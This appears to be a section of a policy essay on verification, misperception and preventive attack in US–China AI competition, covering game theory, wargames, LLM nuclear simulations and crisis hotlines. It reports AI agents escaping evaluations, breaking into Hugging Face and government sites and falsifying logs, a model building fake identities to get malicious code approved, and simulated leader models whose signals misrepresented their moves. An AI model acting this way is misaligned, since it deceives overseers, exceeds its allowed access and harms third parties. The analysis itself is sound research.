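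How much evidence rivals need also depends on what they want. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does and races only because it expects the other to race. They argue that any race worth winning would also bring a serious risk of war, of losing control of the system, and of concentrating power at home. Modest checks might be enough in a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather cheat even if it were sure the other was holding back, so checks have to be good enough to catch cheating. Fearon doubts that two or three states would have much trouble with a pure trust dilemma, because they should be able to solve it by talking. But governments can't see each other's preferences, so Washington might be in a trust dilemma with Beijing and still have to prepare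 for a prisoner's dilemma.

### Reciprocal fear

A householder goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) uses this scene to ask whether a small temptation to strike first can grow into a large one as each side worries about the other's worries. Schelling had called this growth a "multiplier" effect in an earlier RAND paper, *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958).

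Schelling finds that fear of attack does not keep growing between two level-headed, well-informed players. In his example, each side gets 1 if nobody attacks, 0.5 if it carries out a successful surprise attack, −0.5 if it suffers one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or a mechanical fault. If that chance is 20% on both sides, each does better to hold back and can see that the other does too, so the fear stops there. If it is 80% on both sides, both attack at once. The threshold for these payoffs is 50%, and war starts if even one side is above it. If one side's chance is 80% and the other's is 20%, the steadier side has to strike to protect itself, and the unstable side, knowing this, strikes as well.

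When governments rely on imperfect warning systems, each one's fear of attack increases the other's. A radar crew can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber, and guarding against one mistake usually makes the other more common. When a government thinks an attack has become more likely, it tells its officers to act on less evidence, which makes them more likely to retaliate against a false alarm. This puts its rival in more danger, and the rival lowers its own standard of evidence in response. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they leave both countries less safe. An agreement to require more evidence is hard to police because outsiders cannot see how long an officer will wait to be sure. Schelling suggests making the warning systems more accurate, and thinks a rich country might gain from paying to improve its enemy's.

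Agencies that watch a rival's AI projects are warning systems of this sort. AI could make their mistakes more likely and leave less time to correct them. In *Beyond the AI Race*, an essay from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Xiao warns that when trust is low, a rival may mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a coordinated attack, and that the speed of these systems shortens the time available to work out what happened.

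### Why talk is discounted

Fearon shows why governments often cannot correct misread intentions just by telling each other what they are doing. If a state demanded less from opponents that sounded determined to fight, every opponent would sound determined, whether or not it was, and the state would learn nothing from their statements. Promises of peaceful intent have the same weakness. If describing a training run as commercial were enough to keep saboteurs away, a government seeking dominance would describe its run as commercial.

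Misread intentions had grave consequences in July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He was telling the truth, but the Germans knew that Russia had every reason to say this even if it planned to back down. Their foreign secretary had written three days earlier that "some blustering" was certain to come from St Petersburg. The German chancellor was hiding how far he supported Austria, so he avoided asking London directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was much harder for anyone to back down.

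Sometimes a state wants its rival to know the truth but has no safe way to convince it. In 1904 Japan had far better intelligence than Russia about how a war between them would go. The Tsar's advisers thought Japan would never dare to attack and refused to compromise. Japan could not persuade them by praising its own army, and revealing its war plans would have made victory less likely. An AI company faces a similar problem if it can prove its innocence only by opening its code to a competitor's government.

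A signal is believable only if a state with the opposite intentions would be less willing to send it. Fearon lists the usual ways of showing resolve, such as mobilising troops, stationing them abroad, or making public commitments that would embarrass the leader who broke them. A bluffer hesitates to do these things because they are expensive or dangerous. But a sincere government may deliberately risk war to prove that it would fight, so these signals can make war more likely.

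Reassurance uses the same logic in the opposite direction. Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who has modelled trust between states, looks for gestures that a trustworthy state can accept but an untrustworthy one would find too risky. A government could shut down a large share of its AI chips for a year under the other side's observation, which would hurt a bid for dominance more than it hurt ordinary business. Patell and Guest see a problem if superintelligence is as valuable as some people expect, because an aggressive state might accept almost any loss now and wait until it was strong enough to stop pretending. They put more hope in measures that would change what a state could do later, although these are technically hard.

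A check can do the work of a costly gesture if the state under examination can't control the result.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates about any real government. A government believes there is a probability p that a rival's AI project is a bid for dominance. If it is, and nobody interferes, the government loses L. If the government strikes, it loses C, including from any retaliation it expects, and stops the project with probability q.

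If the government holds back, its expected loss is pL. If it strikes, it pays C for certain and still loses (1 − q)pL on average, because the strike may fail. Striking is the cheaper choice when

C + (1 − q)pL < pL, which simplifies to p > C/(qL).

Like Schelling's tipping point, this threshold depends on comparing the cost of attacking wrongly with the cost of wrongly holding back. With C = 30, L = 100 and q = 0.75, the threshold is 30/75, or 0.40. A government that thinks a bid is as likely as not (p = 0.5) therefore strikes, because it expects to lose 42.5 by striking and 50 by waiting.

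In the same example with a verification channel, a check on a harmless project comes back "compliant" 95% of the time and raises an alarm the other 5%. When the project is a real bid, the check wrongly comes back "compliant" 10% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, half of them harmless, the government would see "compliant" for 475 harmless projects and 50 real bids. After that result, the probability of a bid is 50/525, or about 0.10, so the government holds back. If the government had only the builder's promise that the project was harmless, the probability would still be 0.5, because builders in all 1,000 cases would make that promise.

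A check that misses most real bids is hardly better than a promise. If 70% of real bids pass as compliant, 350 bids pass along with 475 harmless projects. The probability that a passing project is a bid falls only to 350/825, about 0.42, so the government still strikes.

| Belief before the check | Real bids that pass | Result | Belief after | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | No check | None | 0.50 | Strike |
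| 0.50 | 10% | Compliant | 0.10 | Hold back |
| 0.50 | 10% | Alarm | 0.95 | Strike |
| 0.50 | 70% | Compliant | 0.42 | Strike |
| 0.30 | No check | None | 0.30 | Hold back |
| 0.30 | 10% | Compliant | 0.04 | Hold back |
| 0.30 | 10% | Alarm | 0.89 | Strike |

The starting belief matters as much as the quality of the check. A government that was 90% sure of a bid would still put its probability at about 0.49 after a "compliant" result from the better check, and would strike. Jervis describes how France and Britain felt very different degrees of threat from Germany between the wars. Real leaders also don't update their beliefs as neatly as this calculation assumes. Fearon finds that they often change their minds during a crisis about an opponent's willingness to fight, but he knows of no clear case in which leaders concluded from an opponent's firmness that their own side was less likely to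 win.

The decision also depends on C, what a government would lose by acting. If C were 75 or more, the threshold would be 1 or higher, and no alarm could make a strike worthwhile. This is roughly the position of a government that expects nuclear retaliation. A government would lose less by covert sabotage, which is lower on the MAIM ladder. With C = 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold falls to about 0.13, and a government that began at 0.5 ends up only just below it after the better check. So a channel that could prevent a missile strike might not prevent hacking.

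The channel might also change q. If it reveals exactly where the chips are, a strike becomes more likely to succeed. Raising q to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 0.40 to 0.33.

### When accurate information provokes

A government that begins at p = 0.3 would never attack without the channel. With the better check, 1,000 such cases would produce 305 alarms, 270 for real bids and 35 for harmless projects. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a real bid to about 0.89, and the government attacks, which happens in about 30% of cases. For the government that began at 0.5, the channel cuts the frequency of attack from 100% to a little under half.

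The watching government gains in both cases by its own accounting. Its expected loss falls from 42.5 to 30.5 when it starts at 0.5, and from 30 to about 19 when it starts at 0.3. It would therefore be sensible for the government to want the channel even where the channel makes war more likely. The calculation leaves out the strike's effects on the other country, so a government's enthusiasm for verification is a poor guide to whether verification will keep the peace.

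Better information about an adversary can make war more likely, as it did in 1939. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the usual account of war as a product of uncertainty fits that case badly. British leaders had been unsure for years how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions partly in the hope of finding a point at which he would be satisfied. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, they became increasingly sure that no concession they could accept would satisfy him, so they stopped looking for a deal. Powell concedes that doubts remained, including German doubts about whether Britain would fight over Poland, but he thinks the two governments would probably have fought even if each had understood the other completely.

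An alarm about a rival's AI project could have the same effect, which may be a reason for the channel to carry more than a verdict. The two sides can resolve a false alarm if the builder has time to explain the odd reading and allow a second check.

### Deterring the bid

So far the example has taken the builder's choice as fixed, but a builder who expects a check may choose differently. Suppose the watching government starts at p = 0.3 and follows the rule above. Without a channel it never strikes, so a bid carries no risk of attack. The better check misses a bid 10% of the time, and the bid survives a strike in a quarter of the other cases, so it gets through only 32.5% of the time. A builder who is tempted but not desperate might well decide that those odds don't justify risking a strike on its data centres.

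Deterrence also requires that restraint make an attack less likely. A government that starts with a 0.5 probability that the project is harmless, and can't find out more, will strike either way, so the builder has no reason to hold back. With the check, a builder who holds back faces a 5% chance of attack, against 90% for one who doesn't. This reassurance may be more valuable than the threat, because it works on builders who never planned a bid and only feared that the other side would assume one.

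This kind of deterrence, though, depends on how believable an alarm is. If the channel works so well that the watching government thinks only 5% of projects are bids, an alarm raises the probability of a bid to 0.49. The government would still strike, and slightly more than half of its strikes would hit harmless projects. If it thinks only 2% are bids, an alarm raises the probability to 0.27 and the government does nothing. A builder who understood this could start a bid and rely on the government to dismiss the alarm as another false one. A second check that fails for different reasons from the first would help a good deal. In the 5% case, alarms from both checks would raise the probability to about 0.94, and a harmless project would seldom set off both.

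### What certainty cannot settle

All of this assumes that the watching government's problem is a lack of information. Fearon and Powell also study cases in which both sides know everything and still fight. Suppose one state will soon become much stronger than the other and offers concessions to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. The declining state needs those concessions to continue for years, but the rising state will have no reason to keep making them once it is strong. The declining state may then attack while it can. Fearon stresses that it may do so because it fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it expects no later attack on itself. He thinks that Russia and Austria faced this problem before 1914. A Russian promise to stay out of the Balkans after its army had grown would have been so clearly unenforceable that there was little point in offering it.

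Powell gives a simple condition for this. Let d be the share of everything at stake that a war would destroy, and let Δ be the coming increase in the rising state's chance of winning one. If both sides care enough about the future, the declining state prefers to fight now when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If a war would destroy a fifth of what the two sides are fighting over, an increase of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it would destroy half or more, no increase is large enough, because Δ can't exceed 1. A nuclear war would probably destroy more than half, so the danger comes from leaders who think a war would be short and do little damage. The model treats war as a fight to the finish, so it applies only loosely to a raid on a few data centres, but such leaders might think they were starting just that kind of limited war.

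Accurate information does little to reassure a government in this situation because, as Jervis points out, even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that a rival won't become aggressive later. It might even make an attack more likely. A worried government has a reason to wait while it is unsure whether AI will bring decisive power, and a channel that settled the question would take away that reason.

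Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, takes nearly the opposite view. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long ambiguous period before AGI, when each side can only guess at the other's progress, and that a faster and more open race might be steadier. In the same volume, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because competitors in a hurry cut corners on safety. Powell's condition suggests that clearer information helps if it shows the coming advantage is small or temporary, but that Kreps's transparent race might end in an attack if the advantage proves large and near.

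A channel can still help with a commitment problem, mostly by making other remedies possible. A rising state sometimes has reason to limit its own growth to avoid being attacked, and Fearon notes that in older European diplomacy a state that gained territory often let its rivals gain some too. A builder could similarly cap its chips or share some of what they produce, but this would do little to reassure a rival unless the rival could count the chips.

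In Powell's analysis, bargaining breaks down when power shifts sharply between one chance to respond and the next. If a government learned of each of its rival's advances within days, and could answer with a demand or an advance of its own, the same total change would come in steps that the two sides might be able to bargain over. Similarly, Jervis recommends breaking large agreements into small ones so that each side loses little if the other cheats once. Neither idea would help much if AI research suddenly sped up and power shifted faster than anyone could check.

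Some concessions create a commitment problem because what a state gives up is also what it would need to resist the next demand. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, largely because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the refusal led to war. Giving up compute poses the same problem. A government that dismantled its best data centres as part of a deal would have less to bargain with the following year, so it might reasonably prefer to limit how both sides use their chips rather than transfer the chips.

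A state may also attack to escape the cost of guarding against a rival indefinitely. Powell illustrates this with a 1953 letter from President Eisenhower to his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles. Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship, and that the country might then have to consider starting the war at the best moment. A channel that made it cheaper to monitor a rival's AI projects would weaken this motive, even if it did not increase trust.

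### Both sides have to know

Reassurance can fail if only one government knows about it. Suppose a check shows that a Chinese project is harmless and Washington believes the result, but nobody tells Beijing. Beijing still has to plan for an American strike, so it moves its chips to several sites, buries the next data centre and perhaps restricts the inspectors. Washington then sees Beijing hiding a project that passed its check, and begins to wonder why. The players in Schelling's game stay calm because each can see the other's situation and knows that the other can see his, but here Beijing doesn't know what Washington has seen.

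This is why Schelling admired President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" plan, which would have let the two superpowers photograph each other's territory from the air. Although governments usually want to keep their plans secret, one that is not planning a surprise attack should want its enemy to discover this "through his own eyes". During the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev tried to give Kennedy this kind of reassurance by letter. As Jervis recounts, he offered to withdraw the missiles and added that the Soviet Union knew it could not successfully attack the United States, so the Americans had no need to strike first.

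A channel for AI would therefore need to carry information in both directions. The state that checks has to report promptly that it is satisfied, and preferably say what it would have done otherwise, because a worried builder can take silence as a sign that a strike is coming. But the report also reaches cheats. In the worked example, the check passes 475 harmless projects and 50 real bids out of 1,000. Telling all 525 builders that they have passed would calm the 475 and let the other 50 know that they have not been detected. A government could reply to everyone and keep the right to check again without notice, which would make the 50 less sure of themselves and burden the 475 very little.

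## What crisis games and simulations show

In the 2010s the US military funded a closed-door simulation in which American and Chinese participants handled a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the dispute, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was alarmed, because the carrier was now harder to attack and seemed ideally placed to launch combat operations. Swaine (2026), who helped organise the simulation, describes it in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*.

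This is one organiser's memory of one move, but the simulation had Chinese participants. In most American games about AI, Americans play the American officials, and a stand-in or nobody plays Beijing. In these games, often called tabletop exercises, participants play officials responding to an invented emergency that unfolds in stages. Nobody designed the games described here to test a verification channel, so they are mostly evidence about how people behave without one.

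### A deadly attack with no known author

RAND runs a series of two-hour exercises called "Day After AGI", in which players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in an emergency. In one, Robot Insurgency, players must first respond to an attack without knowing who launched it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs, each with different players, held over two months from the spring of 2025.

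In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are reported around the world. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and nobody knows their goals. The premise was more speculative in 2025 than it is now. In July 2026, according to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, OpenAI revealed that models undergoing a cyber evaluation had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, an online AI community.

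Of the fifty players, 17 were current or former US government officials and the rest were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. All eleven players in the fourth run were officials, while the third run had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior.

In every run, the players spent part of the first turn trying to work out who was responsible, because the best response to one culprit often ruled out the best response to another.

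| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured |
|---|---|
| The Chinese state | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. |
| Terrorists | Assemble a broad international coalition, preferably including China. |
| An AI agent outside human control | Cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks and stop the agent spreading. |

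A government that wrongly blamed China would be mobilising against the country whose help it most needed. The players therefore also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Washington would see these steps as cautious, but Beijing might see them as preparation for war if it thought Washington was about to blame it, since a country preparing for war would also protect its military communications.

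Uncertainty made the players bolder as well as more careful. They said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would sway them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was itself disruptive.

In every run, players wanted to attack the AI agents once they knew the agents were responsible. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also worried that China or another state would exploit the chaos, and asked for ways to deter this. Yet in all four runs they said cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing about rogue AI, set up beforehand so that both governments would already be familiar with the threat when they had to use it.

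Players in one run noticed that such widespread agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so an ordinary line to Beijing might be unreliable when it was needed. Even if a message got through, the recipient would have reason to wonder who had sent it.

The exercise cannot show whether a back channel would have helped. Nobody played Beijing, so no player had to decide whether to believe a Chinese denial. RAND also announced the true culprit as a fact at the start of the second turn, whereas a real government would get an intelligence assessment with a stated confidence level, perhaps from agencies that disagreed. Smith and colleagues describe what players discussed but do not count votes, so readers cannot tell how many would have acted against China in the first turn.

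A useful follow-up would let players quickly analyse the attack and trace its source. If they made fewer dangerous choices than the first four groups, that would be some evidence that reliable information helps in a crisis. But the information would come from the players' own side, which makes it easier to believe than information from a rival.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis. Here too, international negotiations were too slow to be much use while the crisis lasted. This supports setting up a channel early, although it is little help in deciding what the channel should carry.

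### Acting before the culprit is known

In another RAND exercise, Cyber Surprise, the balance of power starts to shift before any attack. American intelligence learns that China has an AI system that can find and repair weaknesses in software. As China puts the system into use, the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers severe disruption shortly before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but is not conclusive. An AI beyond its operators' control could have launched the attacks, or a third party could be exploiting the confusion.

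*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, in the newsletter fasterplease, describes six sessions that RAND ran in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials. Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or exploit the remaining access before it disappeared, and others raised the possibility of stealing the model. Several described the choice as "use it or lose it". They were willing to take these risks without knowing who had launched the attacks or what the Chinese system could do. They also didn't know how far comparable American models had progressed, which is information that no channel to Beijing could have provided.

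The players in Robot Insurgency mostly feared another attack, while those in Cyber Surprise feared a permanent loss. The second fear is close to the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described. If that explains the players' behaviour, proof that Beijing had not launched the attacks would have removed only one of their reasons for sabotage, because the Chinese system would still have been closing off American access. The two exercises had different scenarios and perhaps quite different players, so the comparison is only suggestive.

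In another set of games, by contrast, players who were less sure that a government was behind a cyberattack responded more slowly and tentatively, according to a think-tank report that The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted. The attacker was hardest to identify in a game about Russia. One comment was that players needed to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". A slow response gives an innocent government time to explain itself, but a guilty one can use that time to continue the attack.

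Sometimes players cannot tell whether a foreign government is involved. In RAND's Societal Warfare scenario, which was run seven times between June 2025 and April 2026, China uses an information campaign to exploit Americans' anger about AI taking jobs and about AI safety, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report, players struggled to decide in time who was responsible and how to respond, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart. A fire at a data centre might be the work of a local activist, a foreign agent, or an activist whom a foreign agent had encouraged. A verification channel that covered only chips and training runs would not help them tell which.

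In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, covered in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an important advantage favoured a more aggressive response. The theory of preventive attack would predict this. But players who already favoured confrontation may also have been more inclined to believe in the advantage, and a discussion among a dozen or so players can't separate the two explanations.

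RAND has since started to examine preventive attack directly with a game called Breakwater. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) examines the conditions under which one side might use cyberattacks, military force or other means to slow its rival's AI progress. The designers want to know how beliefs about the course and timing of AI development affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. So far they have only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, and the game does not yet provide an estimate of how likely an attack is. Breakwater could be a good way to test a verification channel. The designers could let some groups check the other side's progress and compare how often groups attacked with and without those checks.

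That comparison would need many runs because players' backgrounds give them biases that are hard to measure, and the same person may decide differently on another day, according to a War on the Rocks discussion of wargaming methods. Games also make people unrealistically keen to act. Someone who has come to manage an invented crisis for two hours is unlikely to recommend doing nothing, so the players' eagerness for sabotage in Cyber Surprise may come partly from the format.

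### Language models as national leaders

Researchers can run a game many more times if AI models play it. In an early experiment in 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI presented a wargame on the same problem to policymakers in *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024). The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to a later summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and changes in how the scenario was framed affected them strongly.

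*Artificial Instinct* (2024), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, compared how a human committee and a committee played by GPT-4 handled the same confrontation near Taiwan. Staff members played China and responded to each committee separately. Because there was only one committee of each kind, any difference between them could have come from the particular people involved.

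*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a longer test, in which AI models played the leaders of two fictional nuclear-armed superpowers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and an actual move, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at once. The 30 available moves, adapted from Herman Kahn's 1965 escalation ladder, ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw a description of each move but not its place in the order.

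At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After a model made a nuclear threat or strike, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Models could also choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, but none ever did, even when losing badly. The most accommodating move they made was a return to the starting position, which accounted for about 7% of moves.

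Those results depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models, but it won six of eight games with a deadline. Payne scores the severity of moves on a scale that reaches 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, and GPT-5.2's typical peak rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Its opponents predicted restraint based on its earlier behavior, and continued to do so until the end. In one game, Gemini wrote that its rival's habit of empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but still forecast that the rival would hold back.

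Deadlines may matter in AI rivalry too, because a government that thinks its rival is weeks from a decisive lead faces something like a deadline. But Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features.

The models' reasoning also reflected the wording of their instructions. In some scenarios, a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Claude gave this as a reason to press ahead. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, and the models sometimes reasoned that a reputation for unpredictability was an asset. Every game also ended with a winner. A player in such a game has less reason to compromise than a president who must govern the country afterwards, which may help explain why no model used the concessions. Payne suggests other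 explanations, including that training may have made capitulation harder for models to learn than escalation.

Some commentators take the study as proof that AI in military decision systems will create dangerous new routes to escalation, and others as a sign that AI will make wargaming cheap and automatic. According to War on the Rocks, both sweeping conclusions rest on a misunderstanding of what wargames are. League and Dawson (2026) also used AI players, in a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, and conclude in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows the source of AI escalation.

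Some organisers already use AI to play the absent rival. In July 2026 CSIS ran an exercise for members of two committees of the US House of Representatives in which an AI agent played Beijing. This helps when no Chinese officials are available, but Payne's results suggest that the agent's behaviour could change a great deal with the choice of model and the wording of its instructions, though newer models have since replaced the ones Payne tested.

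### Whether anyone believes the messages

Fearon's theory implies that a rival should ignore a threat that the sender can make without penalty or commitment. Dustin Tingley and Barbara Walter tested this with human volunteers in a 2011 laboratory experiment, *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* One player chose whether to challenge another, who could first send such a threat. The threats still deterred challengers in the early rounds, and people who had sent them became more eager to fight.

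Messages with nothing to back them up can influence the people who receive them, at least for a while, and the sender as well. But those players were trying to frighten someone off, while a government with a harmless AI project has to calm its rival, and people may believe reassurances less readily than threats. The volunteers also had no intelligence agencies to consult and far less to lose than a government would.

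Payne's study is a rough equivalent for machines, because it recorded what each model announced and what it then did. Signals matched moves about 70% of the time overall, but only half the time for Gemini. Claude's average understates the problem, because its signals were accurate 84% of the time on low-level moves but far less often on higher ones. In the middle of the range, where nuclear threats begin, 70% of its moves were more severe than it had announced, as were 60% at the highest levels. The record of play available to its opponents showed this pattern, but they did not adapt.

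Jervis's advice to break large agreements into small ones has a possible weakness. A government can keep its word on small matters until a large one makes cheating worthwhile, and by then its good record may have made the rival less watchful. A channel that checked only minor declarations could have the same weakness. Real governments may not behave as Claude did in a fictional nuclear war, since they have to live with their reputations for much longer than the simulation's 40 turns.

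Payne also built accidents into the game. The program occasionally replaces a model's chosen move with a more severe one, to represent a technical failure, a misunderstanding or an unauthorised act. Only the side that had the accident knows it was one, so its rival has to guess whether the move was deliberate. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games.

An incident channel lets a government explain accidents like these, but it works only if that government wants to explain them. The models sometimes saw an advantage in their rival's ignorance. Claude reasoned that one accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing", because the rival would take both moves as part of one plan. Gemini, playing against itself, decided to use the impression that it was more reckless than it really was. In another game, though, Claude worried that its accident had shown how reluctant it was to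 escalate on purpose.

In two of the games, an accident generated by the program badly misrepresented GPT-5.2's intentions by turning its choice into all-out nuclear war. In one, it had chosen an expanded nuclear campaign that it described as strictly limited to military targets. In the other, it had chosen a final nuclear warning. Both games ended there, so no explanation could have helped.

Mutual credibility did not reliably keep the peace either. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Payne concludes that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict, but this was only one game. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. The outcomes seem to have differed because the copies of Claude believed each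 other's threats, while the copies of GPT-5.2 believed each other's restraint.

In Payne's game, the models could announce restraint but could not prove it or show that a strike had been an accident, so the game tests communication without verification. Researchers could add an unreliable method of verification and vary how often it failed to see whether the models relied on it sensibly. Because the same game can be run hundreds of times, this would be much cheaper than assembling former officials, but the results would need comparison with human players before anyone applied them to Washington or Beijing.

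## Direct lines for warnings and explanations

A program invented the accidents in Payne's simulation, but in 2026 real AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, began to cause them too. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. The company reported no evidence that individual records had been exposed. Australia is a close American ally. If the model had got into a Chinese government service, Beijing would have had to decide whether this was a company's mistake or an American operation, and Washington would have needed a way to explain it.

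### Accidents that could pass for attacks

Other incidents looked more like espionage. Nearly 700 agents took part in the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and falsified logs to hide their activity, according to a Reuters report that VOA cites. OpenAI's agents also got into several US government websites, and similar reports about other laboratories followed, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*.

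An investigator in Beijing who found such an agent would see an American company's model, probably working from American servers and trying to hide its activity. A covert operation would leave much the same evidence, although a careful intelligence service might avoid a tool so easily traced to its own country. The company's records might not help if the agent had tampered with them. Christopher LaRoche described nearly this case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that he thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Xiao, at Tsinghua University, has the same worry.

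The best-known incidents all involved American models, so the first notices on a US–China line might well be American confessions. A prompt confession would be awkward for Washington, but it is easier to believe than a denial issued after Beijing has found the agent. A government that was deliberately attacking would have little reason to draw attention to the intrusion.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted by VOA, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A direct line for notices is much better suited to accidents because an attacker won't report its own attack, although the victim can still use the line to ask about it.

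### Seven steps, and how each can fail

Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent gets into the network of a Chinese electricity company. The table shows how an explanation would get from the American company to Beijing.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company notices that its agent has left the test environment. | The agent hides its tracks, or the Chinese victim notices first. |
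| Report at home | The company tells the US government. | The company's lawyers want to wait, and no law obliges it to hurry. |
| Judgement | Officials compare the event with an agreed threshold. | The threshold is vague, so they argue about it or keep quiet. |
| Sending | A duty officer in Washington sends the message. | The line is down, or the officer can't find anyone to approve the text. |
| Authentication | A duty officer in Beijing confirms that the message came from the US government. | Beijing suspects a forgery, perhaps by the same agent. |
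| Answer | Someone with authority replies. | Nobody picks up, or the person who does cannot speak for the government. |
| Follow-up | The two sides stop the agent and compare evidence. | Washington cannot stop the agent, or neither side will show its logs. |

A faster line would save little time, because sending the message is usually the quickest step and most of the delay comes earlier. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state government, not to Washington, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. China's cybersecurity rules of the same year required network operators to report serious incidents within hours. In the example, Beijing might therefore hear from the electricity company long before Washington heard from the developer. The first message on the line would then be a Chinese question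 about an incident American officials didn't know about.

If they were honest, officials in Washington would say they didn't know yet. A guilty government would say the same, so the answer would gain them only a little time unless they could soon add details, such as which company's agent was involved and how to block it.

A warning also has to reach the right people inside the government that receives it. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews, who saw what could have been a missile from an American submarine. The alert went up to President Boris Yeltsin, whose nuclear briefcase was activated before the crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

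Even a message that passes authentication may be untrue, and finding that out takes separate checks.

### The line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, one of Nikita Khrushchev's letters took about half a day to reach President Kennedy in full. When the crisis ended, Moscow announced by radio that it would withdraw the missiles, partly to save time. The two governments agreed on a direct link the following June and opened it on 30 August 1963. The link carried text, though popular accounts describe a red telephone. A cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki joined teleprinters in the two capitals, and a radio circuit through Tangier was the backup. Each side wrote in its own language and left translation to the other. Writing gave both leaders time to think and avoided the risk of misjudging a tone of voice.

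Authentication was simple and strong. Each government prepared the code tapes for its own outgoing messages, delivered copies to the other's terminal through its embassy, and used each tape only once. A message that decoded properly had to come from somebody who held the matching tape. Operators also tested the link every hour, often with passages of literature, to notice faults quickly.

The link's first serious use came on 5 June 1967, when Israel attacked Egypt. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, sent a message that morning, and he and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about twenty during the war. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled having to get the line patched through to the White House. Johnson's first message was addressed to "Comrade Kosygin", which the American operators had picked up from their Soviet counterparts,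 and people in Moscow wondered whether the president was making fun of them.

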